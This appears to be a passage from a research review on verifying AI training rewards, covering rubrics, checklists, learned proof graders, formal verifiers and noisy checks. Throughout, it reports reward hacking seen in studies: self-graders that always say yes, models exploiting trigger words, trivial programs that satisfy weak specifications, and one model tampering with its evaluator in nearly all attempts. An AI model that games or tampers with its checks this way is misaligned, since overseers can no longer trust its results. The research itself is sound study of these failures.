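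GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from the model learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond result mostly avoids this problem, since a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, and the gain there was much smaller.

Experts or a stronger model still have to provide the reference answers, and somebody should look for criteria like the one about immulcifiers. The method also needs criteria that fit each question. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used one generic list for every question, with items such as "response is concise". The method is therefore hard to apply to work whose merits become clear only on reading it. For example, an editor who can explain why a short story is good could hardly have written the list of criteria before reading it.

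Rubrics can be useful even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. It also reports that combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Checklists written from the instruction

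Some tasks need no reference answer because the request contains the criteria. If a user wants exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", anyone can turn that into three yes-or-no questions. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to write such checklists, most with five to eight items. A model judge answers yes or no to each item, and the reward is the share of items marked yes. An answer with three bullet points about Paris that uses the word "travel" gets 2/3.

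Splitting the judgement into separate items makes the reward less noisy. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average over *K* items is at most 1/(4*K*), which is 0.25 for one item and 0.05 for five. In practice, one judge reading one answer tends to make related mistakes, so the reduction is smaller. Splitting also gives partial credit to incomplete work. An answer that breaks one of five requirements still gets 0.8, even if the user would throw it away.

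The difference was large for a weak judge. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 48% of the answers that met every requirement when it judged each answer as a whole. When it judged item by item, it recognised 87% of the requirements that an answer had met. Part of the gap arose because the judge applied standards that weren't in the rules, for example by doubting that *1984* is science fiction. In training, checklists beat whole-answer judgements by 3.4 points with this judge, but whole-answer judgements did slightly better with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

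Dash and colleagues chose a setting where they could find out how good the built checks were. They trained Command R7B, a small model from the company Cohere, on 56,339 prompts with requirements such as length limits and forbidden words. A program can check all of these exactly, but the main runs didn't use it. The scores are on IFEval, which tests the same kinds of requirement:

| Source of the reward | IFEval score |
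|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 73.9% |
| Checklist with GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 84.2% |
| Checklist with GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 85.0% |
| The exact program | 88.9% |

The best of the built checks raised the score by 11.1 points, about three quarters of the gain from the exact program. I find this the most informative comparison of a built check with a real one because the rest of the training was the same.

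Shorter runs show why the remaining quarter was lost. After 200 training steps, the model trained with the larger judge was 3.2 points behind the one trained with the exact program. Replacing DeepSeek-R1's checklists with the true list of requirements recovered 2.6 of those points, so most of the loss came from writing the criteria and only 0.6 points from judging answers against them. Those runs used a strong judge, though. When the untrained Command R7B did the judging, the score didn't improve at all.

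This comparison is possible because the requirements can be checked definitively, such as whether a response avoids a word, but that also limits what we can conclude from it. A judge might do much worse at deciding whether an apology sounds sincere. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that checklists may not suit subjective tasks, where the requirements don't break down into separate yes-or-no items. They also tested only one size of model and one kind of task.

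### A model that marks its own answers

The 11.1 points came from a separate, much larger judge. Dash and colleagues also tried having Command R7B judge its own answers, which avoids the need for a second model and would be the only option if no stronger judge existed.

A model that judges its own answers can raise its reward by changing them or by saying yes to them more often, and training pushes it towards both. With a separate judge, it could only change its answers. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps while the marks it gave itself went up. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse".

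They prevented it by also training the model as a judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent answers. A recent answer counted as a positive example only if at least 75% of the model's repeated votes on an item were yes, and as a negative one only if at most 37.5% were. They also penalised yes votes on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. With these changes and eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0%, a gain of about 3 points. That run had 100 steps and the runs with separate judges had 500, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Even this modest gain depended on the labelled examples, so self-marking still needed an outside source of correct judgements.

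### Checks for work on a computer

When an agent edits a spreadsheet or changes a setting, it leaves the result on the machine, where an ordinary program can inspect it. The difficulty is writing a separate program for every task. Tencent's Hy Frontier Team automated this for an agent that operates a computer from screenshots, as *UI-Mate* (2026) describes:

1. A generator, which is a language model, sets up a starting state with the necessary applications and files. It also makes a reference state, in which the task is complete.
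2. A separate agent writes the checking program from the task's specification. It doesn't see how the generator made the reference state.
3. The program runs on both states. It must fail the starting state and pass the reference state, or the task is dropped or repaired.
4. Further tests look for mistakes that these two states can't reveal.

Suppose the task is to sort a sales table by date and save it as a PDF. A program that only checks for a PDF would fail the starting state, which has none, and pass the reference state. But it would also pass a PDF of the unsorted table. Both models might also have missed the sorting requirement, and then the reference state would be wrong too.

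The further tests therefore use other end states. Some are near misses, such as the unsorted PDF, and a check that accepts one is too lenient. Others are legitimate alternatives, such as a PDF with a different file name when the user didn't specify one, and a check that rejects one is too strict. DeepSeek did something similar for R1's programming problems, but it relied on correct and incorrect solutions written by people, whereas this process generates both kinds itself.

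Running real agents on the task exposes other faults. A setting may be lost when the machine starts up, or an application may store a correct result in an unexpected form. Fixing a fault can mean changing the files, the reference state, the check or, if the request was ambiguous, the instruction. The repaired task must then pass all the tests again.

The resulting agent fully completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the model it started from. This gain doesn't measure how good the checks are, because the training also included imitating successful runs, and the benchmark is Tencent's own.

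The Tencent team built its checks automatically, but it collected recordings of people doing real tasks to serve as examples to imitate. The team relied on people for these because automatic collection favoured tasks that agents could already do and tasks that were easy to set up.

The method can check only results that a program can read from the state of the machine. It can confirm that a presentation has ten slides and the right sales figures, but not that it would persuade a board of directors. The method also needs a generator that can produce the finished state. This should be easier than the agent's task, since the generator can presumably write the finished file with code, while the agent has to produce it by clicking and typing.

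### Formal proofs

Mathematics has the best-developed checks, but an answer key is of little use when the task is to prove a theorem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

A formal proof checker such as Lean rejects proofs with such flaws, but it verifies only that the code proves the statement written in the code. Somebody still has to check that this is the statement the mathematician intended, and that the code matches the argument in the paper.

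OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, shows why this matters. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution from an unreleased model, together with a Lean proof. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took only another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

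A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the two versions and found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the written proof that mathematicians are trying to follow hasn't been formally checked.

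### A learned grader for written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose, and DeepSeek left such proofs out of R1's training. Less than a year later, Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, trained a language model to grade them.

They began with 17,503 contest problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give it a score, with the reward:

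reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

This reward depends only on the score, so the grader could earn the full reward by inventing faults in a proof that was bad for some other reason. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians also mark the grader's analyses, and used these marks to train a second grader to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Adding the second grader's assessment to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. But the second grader also produced those figures, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

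The next step was to train a model to write proofs, with the grader supplying the reward. When this model had to judge its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues responded by rewarding honesty:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A worthless proof that the model presents as perfect gets 0. If the model admits the proof is worthless and correctly explains why, it gets 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. This closes much of the loophole that Dash and colleagues ran into, because the grader scores the proof and the model can't raise that score by praising its own work.

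As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Because mathematicians would have been slow to label them all, the grader examined each new proof many times, and the second grader checked every fault it reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the second grader confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof got a score of 1. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were thrown out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling completely.

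The method works because confirming a fault that has already been pointed out is easier than finding it, which is Wei's asymmetry applied to the checking itself. It fails when the grader misses a fault every time. The flawed proof then gets a 1, and the next grader is trained on that wrong score. Shao and colleagues say that their spot checks agreed well with expert judgement.

Mathematicians also graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had each passed 64 automatic gradings, and the model usually identified real faults in its proofs of the others. This is strong evidence that a learned grader can judge proofs of contest problems.

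This check takes a lot of computation, however. The search on the hardest problems began with 64 proofs and 64 gradings of each, or 4,096 gradings per problem before any revision. The method also depended on mathematicians to grade the early proofs and analyses. It is uncertain how well it would carry over from contest problems, which are known to have fairly short solutions, to research, where a proof can run to hundreds of pages and rely on dozens of other papers.

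### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on open research problems, all produced by the same unreleased model. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it is providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and will add more. The Lean versions cover about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on prose arguments, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of them might contain errors.

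OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on the same faulty construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure includes only faults found early, and careful review of a major result can take years. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

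We can't tell from the release how often the model's proofs are right. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Even a complete set of Lean proofs would not address some of the mathematicians' complaints. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows, but not whether the explanation is clear or the result interesting.

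Later in October, OpenAI claimed another major result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

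## Whether a check stays accurate when a model is trained against it

Shao and colleagues had to keep retraining their grader as the proofs it marked improved. Any check used in training has a similar problem, because its accuracy is known only for the answers people tested it on, and training shifts the model's answers towards whatever the check accepts. If checks don't stay accurate during training, a check built for open-ended work will be less useful than its measured accuracy suggests.

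### The arithmetic of checking errors

Suppose 5% of a model's attempts at a task are good, and the check wrongly passes 5% of the bad attempts and wrongly fails 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, an average of 45 of the 50 good ones and 47.5 of the 950 bad ones pass. So 92.5 attempts earn a reward, and only about 49% of them are good.

The share of passing attempts that are good is low almost entirely because of false passes. Eliminating false fails would raise it only to 51%, but cutting false passes from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. The share is lower on harder tasks because they produce more bad attempts for each good one.

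Half the rewards going to bad work sounds ruinous. It needn't be, because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem with each other, and a good attempt still passes far more often than a bad one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows if the errors are random. The direction of learning depends on one number:

J = chance that a good attempt passes − chance that a bad attempt passes

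In the example, J is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. If J is positive, good attempts become more common. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. Here is what that formula gives for the same check on tasks of different difficulty:

| Attempts that are good | Rewarded attempts that are good | Learning speed, compared with a perfect check |
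|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 82% | 82% |
| 5% | 49% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 12% |

Even in the bottom row, the model moves in the right direction, though at an eighth of the speed.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python while flipping some of its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Under their theory, noise changes only how long training takes, so a noisy run should eventually catch up with a clean one. But real runs are limited in length. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that with J at 0.3 these models ended at 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the mix of errors, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

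Moderate noise often does surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best unit-test score in a run was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, when the marks carry no information. Most settings had only one run, so small differences mean little. Models also vary in how much noise they can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a Qwen model lost only about 4 points on a maths benchmark when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

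### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The errors real checks make usually follow a pattern. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out that rules that compare answers tend to reject correct ones written in an unexpected form, whereas model judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong ones.

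An error that depends on some feature of the answer gives the model something to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can mark these perfectly, so they could add a known fault to the check and follow both the reward and the true success rate:

| Fault added to the check | True success rate during training |
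|---|---|
| Flips some marks at random | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | Rises more slowly, to a similar level |
| Fails every answer written in English | Rises much more slowly |
| Passes answers close to the right one | Stalls below the normal level |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite opening | Stalls below the normal level |
| Passes any answer with a certain programming term | Falls almost to zero |

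False fails did limited damage because the models could learn to avoid them. When the check failed everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. (The other found a way to confuse the program that detected the language.)

False passes were worse. When the check accepted approximate answers, nearly every attempt was passing by about step 50. Learning then stopped because the marks no longer differed.

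The two word faults had different effects because of what else each word led the model to write. An answer with a polite opening can still contain correct arithmetic. The programming term led the model to write program code and then make up the output, because it could not run the code. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final success rate was 85.6% with a clean check, 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the programming term.

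The error rate at the start of training didn't predict any of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues made the check accept approximate answers only if they fell on one side of the true value, which halved the accepted range. The new check made fewer errors at first, but the models trained on it did worse, probably because it steadily pushed them towards overestimates or underestimates.

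An imperfect check doesn't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used programming tests that were already weak instead of adding faults, and its analysis plan was registered in advance. Faulty programs kept passing throughout training, but their share didn't grow in any of the three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. They explain such cases by suggesting that the model couldn't learn to trigger the errors. A gap in the tests for one problem is of little use on the next, unlike a word that fools the check on every problem.

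### An exact check of the wrong thing

Dafny is a programming language designed for formal verification. The programmer writes a specification, such as "the result is the largest number in the list", and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A program that passes has been proved to meet its specification, so false passes in the ordinary sense should be very rare.

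In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used this verifier to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems translated into Dafny. Over 430 steps, the average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Tan then looked at the logged answers to five of those problems. Successful answers were often very short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned zero. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The reward also gave partial credit to code that compiled but did not pass verification, which favoured safe templates.

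The score of 0.581 therefore mixes real solutions with empty ones, and five problems are too few to estimate the proportion. The verifier's results were correct each time, since a program that always returns zero meets a specification that asks only for a non-negative number, but such a program doesn't solve the problem the specification was supposed to describe. Lean also can't check whether a specification describes the intended problem.

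To fix this, Tan filtered the tasks. A language model rated each one on its difficulty, how faithfully its specification described the problem, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the first run's source passed, and tasks from other sources brought the total to 1,149. When Tan repeated the training on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Part of the drop from the earlier 0.581 must come from harder problems, because the filter also removed easy ones.

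A later run did better on the filtered tasks. It used a 30-billion-parameter model, which had up to four attempts at each problem and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. Training raised the share of held-out problems it solved from 5.4% to 31.1%. So a model could learn something useful from training against the verifier, provided that the specifications were worth meeting. But the run changed the model, the number of attempts and the reward together, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

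Gupta and Joshi describe similar failures with other programs. In one study, models had to find the rule behind a set of examples, but the check depended only on how each example was labelled. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule. A stricter check, which a list of labels couldn't satisfy, kept the reward close to the true success rate.

In another study, the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Tampering failed at first and became less common, but later it worked. By the end, one model was tampering in 99.9% of its attempts at the problems and solving 1.2% of the problems. Tampering emerged most readily when models were rarely rewarded for honest solutions, which is normally the case on hard tasks.

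### Gains from random rewards

Tan's rewards rose faster than the model's ability. But test scores can also rise when the rewards are meaningless. Rulin Shao and others reported the best-known case in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained a maths model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, with randomly assigned rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards.

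Random rewards give good and bad attempts the same chance of passing, so J is zero and the gain can't have come from the rewards teaching the model which answers were right. The gain was largely limited to Qwen models (Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse), and most of it disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Old habits.** *Spurious Rewards* argued that with random rewards, GRPO's usual cap on the size of each update strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. The Qwen model tended to reason in the style of program code, which happened to work well on these problems.
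- **Memory.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argued that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, as Gupta and Joshi report. On newly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised, correct rewards produced steady gains. Random ones produced small and unstable gains at best, and inverted ones made performance collapse.
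- **Less variety.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the cap carries too little information to teach correctness. Under random rewards, it mainly affects how varied the model's answers are. According to Gupta and Joshi, this study saw gains in models outside the Qwen family too, which memory of one benchmark can't easily explain.
- **Dormant ability.** *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the result depends on what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt. If it sometimes behaves usefully, random updates may make that behaviour more common. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts even when they trained on identical attempts with identical random rewards.

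These explanations are partly compatible, and the experiments differ in their models, prompts and settings. I think the arithmetic test is the most useful for judging checks, because it rules out memory as an explanation and correct rewards then clearly work best.

The puzzle weakens a lot of other evidence, because a higher score after training doesn't show that the check was good unless the same training with random rewards gives a lower score. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

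### Two ways to fail with a rubric

Researchers know that random rewards are meaningless, but when a model judge scores answers against a rubric, a rising score could come from better answers, mistakes by the judge or faults in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The team works at Scale AI and includes Gunjal, who led the work on rubric rewards described earlier, so this critical test comes from people who helped develop the method.

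They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge supplying the rewards. Three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel that graded the answers without affecting the training. Two comparisons then separate the possible failures:

- **Verifier failure.** The training judge and the panel apply the same rubric to the same answer. If the judge credits a criterion that all three panel members reject, Mahmoud and colleagues count the credit as wrong.
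- **Gaps in the rubric.** The panel compares the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If the trained model wins only with the rubric, then the rubric is missing something.

Before training, the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and most of its disagreements were false passes.

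Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit, and calculated how much of that credit was wrong:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

The starting figure of 39% is much higher than the roughly 10% of all medical criteria that the judge wrongly credited because, like the earlier 49%, it is a share of only the criteria the judge credited. The rise to 65% matters more, because it means that training increasingly produced answers that only the weak judge accepted. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

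The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of a criterion that asked for several things, such as giving a lower dose without the reason for it. In the second, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the third, the judge accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same. This suggests that the mistakes come from how models apply rubrics, and that a stronger judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often.

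The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

Despite this evidence, the panel's comparison of medical answers from the original model and the one trained with the strong judge casts doubt on the strong judge as a solution. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

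The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, and the average changes show what had happened:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material, so a model can earn most of the reward by adding facts, warnings and formatting. As training went on, answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The link to the rubric weights is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that changing the weights would prevent the problem.

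A rubric's author can list what a good answer about chest pain should mention, but could hardly list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might contain.

The panel's preference for the original model might be a mistake, since the panel consists of models and may overlook a medical point that the rubric would have made it look for. But model judges are known to favour long answers, and this panel preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain the result. The panel's grades on individual criteria also agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A bigger limitation is that each setting had only one training run.

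HealthBench didn't reveal the decline, probably because it also uses rubrics, which put about three quarters of their weight on what an answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues measured their gain of up to 31% on the same benchmark. That gain may be real, but a benchmark like this is poorly suited to showing whether answers got worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest remedy with a measured effect, which is to remove a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. With a fixed rubric, a superficial way to satisfy one criterion earns marks at every step. For example, a model might meet "well organised" by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the question. Yang and colleagues marked all attempts at a question against the same reduced list so that the marks could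 be compared.

The first experiment measured the problem without dropout. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, provided the rewards. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge that cost twenty times as much both graded the model's answers on a separate benchmark. In medicine, the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%, while the score given by the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

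The stronger judge's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, show what dropout achieved:

| Model size | Medicine: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science: none | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

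Dropout helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. It needs no extra calls to the judge, so it adds almost no computation. But it only reduces the decline. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points, about three quarters as much, with half the criteria dropped.

Stopping training early would have worked better than dropout. Without dropout, the largest model peaked at 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, well above its scores late in training with dropout. The training judge's score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show when to stop. Occasionally testing the model with a stronger judge can find the peak, as it did here.

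Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that takes less compute. They let the model see the rubric while it writes, then measure how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. The difference between the probabilities with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In training with the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the weak judge's score was still rising.

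### Finding out which faults a model will learn

A real judge has many faults, so researchers usually can't tell which one a model has learned to use. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a testbed with a fault planted in the scoring. One judge scores the answer normally. Another checks for a single feature, such as the answer praising itself, and adds a bonus when it finds it. The difference between the scores with and without the bonus shows how much of the reward comes from the planted fault.

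The experiments covered four kinds of fault on each of two sets of tasks. The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two, the feature that earned the bonus was probably too rare in the model's ordinary answers for training to reinforce it.

The model picked up the feature within about 120 steps when good answers already tended to have it, but took more than 450 when the feature was much more common in bad answers. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that some of their trigger words became more common only because they tended to appear in correct answers. A model may therefore learn the most natural-looking faults first.

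The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training with a judge that had no planted bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with a judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, the scores of some models trained with biased judges hardly declined. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model had some of the same biases they had planted in the judges.

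Gupta and Joshi also built an agent that searches the training logs for the start of such behaviour without seeing how the judge works. They report that it flagged all six affected runs. Its warnings can help developers decide when to stop and investigate, but not how to repair the judge. The planted faults were also simpler than those in a real judge.

### What a better judge can and can't fix

A better judge can fix errors in applying the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge wrongly gave credit far less often than the weak one, and that these errors did not become more common. Overall quality, as rated without a rubric, also fell less than half as much as it did with the weak judge.

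Developers may not need the better judge at every step. In the experiments with sums, Egashira and colleagues rescued the stalled runs by replacing the faulty check with a perfect one on every tenth step. The run that had collapsed needed the perfect check on every second step. The models usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty check, but combined it with correct answers.

Patching a judge against known tricks is less dependable. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge sometimes accepted empty or meaningless answers, and half of the training runs on one set of maths problems collapsed as a result. Training the judge further on the tricks already found prevented every such collapse, but a new search found other tricks that still fooled it between 9% and 31% of the time.

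No judge can supply a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Tan's verifier applied its specifications perfectly, and the model still earned rewards for a program that always returned zero. Fixing such failures requires changing the specification or the rubric, for example with Tan's filtering or with added penalties for padding and false claims. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work that added such penalties, but people can write penalties only for failures they have thought of. Dropout can't add the missing criteria either, since it only removes criteria.

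Answers that fool a weaker judge may also fool a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced answers that also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality. The trained model won 89.6% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. When the training reward, the independent judge's scores and the benchmark results are all high, only a person reading the answers is likely to notice a problem.

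## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks

Developers could avoid unreliable judges by training only on maths and code, where checks are close to exact, and hoping that the skill carries over to everything else. Karpathy keeps his "fingers crossed" for this generalisation. If skill carried over reliably, it would matter much less that some tasks can't be checked automatically.

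Skill learned on checkable tasks may carry over because other tasks call for the same habits. Solving a hard maths problem takes planning, noticing mistakes and going back to try another way, and R1-Zero did more checking and backtracking as its training went on. A lawyer drafting a contract needs these habits too. But the skill may not carry over, because a maths problem states everything the solver needs and has one right answer, while a client often leaves out the fact that matters most. A check on the final answer also gives no credit for tact or a lively style, so training could weaken these without affecting the reward.

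### Practising maths and imitating it

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on maths alone. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems, using only solutions with correct answers. They then tested both copies on other subjects.

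Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran nearly the same experiment again with the same starting model and maths problems that Huan's team had released. They added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been through training as an assistant. The table gives the change in each score, in points:

| Test | Imitation (Huan) | Reinforcement learning (Huan) | Reinforcement learning, same model (Cheng) | Reinforcement learning, Gemma (Cheng) |
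|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths) | +24.6 | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −7.8 | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +13.3 | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +57.9 | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | −2.8 | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | −8.3 | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense) | −29.5 | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
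| IFEval (following instructions) | −26.9 | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | −33.4 | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

In the original experiment, reinforcement learning on maths improved every score, while imitation lowered most of the scores outside maths and science. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast among more than 20 released models. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which mostly makes some of its existing ways of writing more common, while imitation pulls every word towards another model's way of writing. Huan and colleagues compared word choices before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation had also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

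In the repeat, however, the same model got worse at following instructions and spotting made-up claims, and Gemma declined on most of the tests outside maths. Gemma gained only 2 points on MATH-500, so it had little new skill to carry over.

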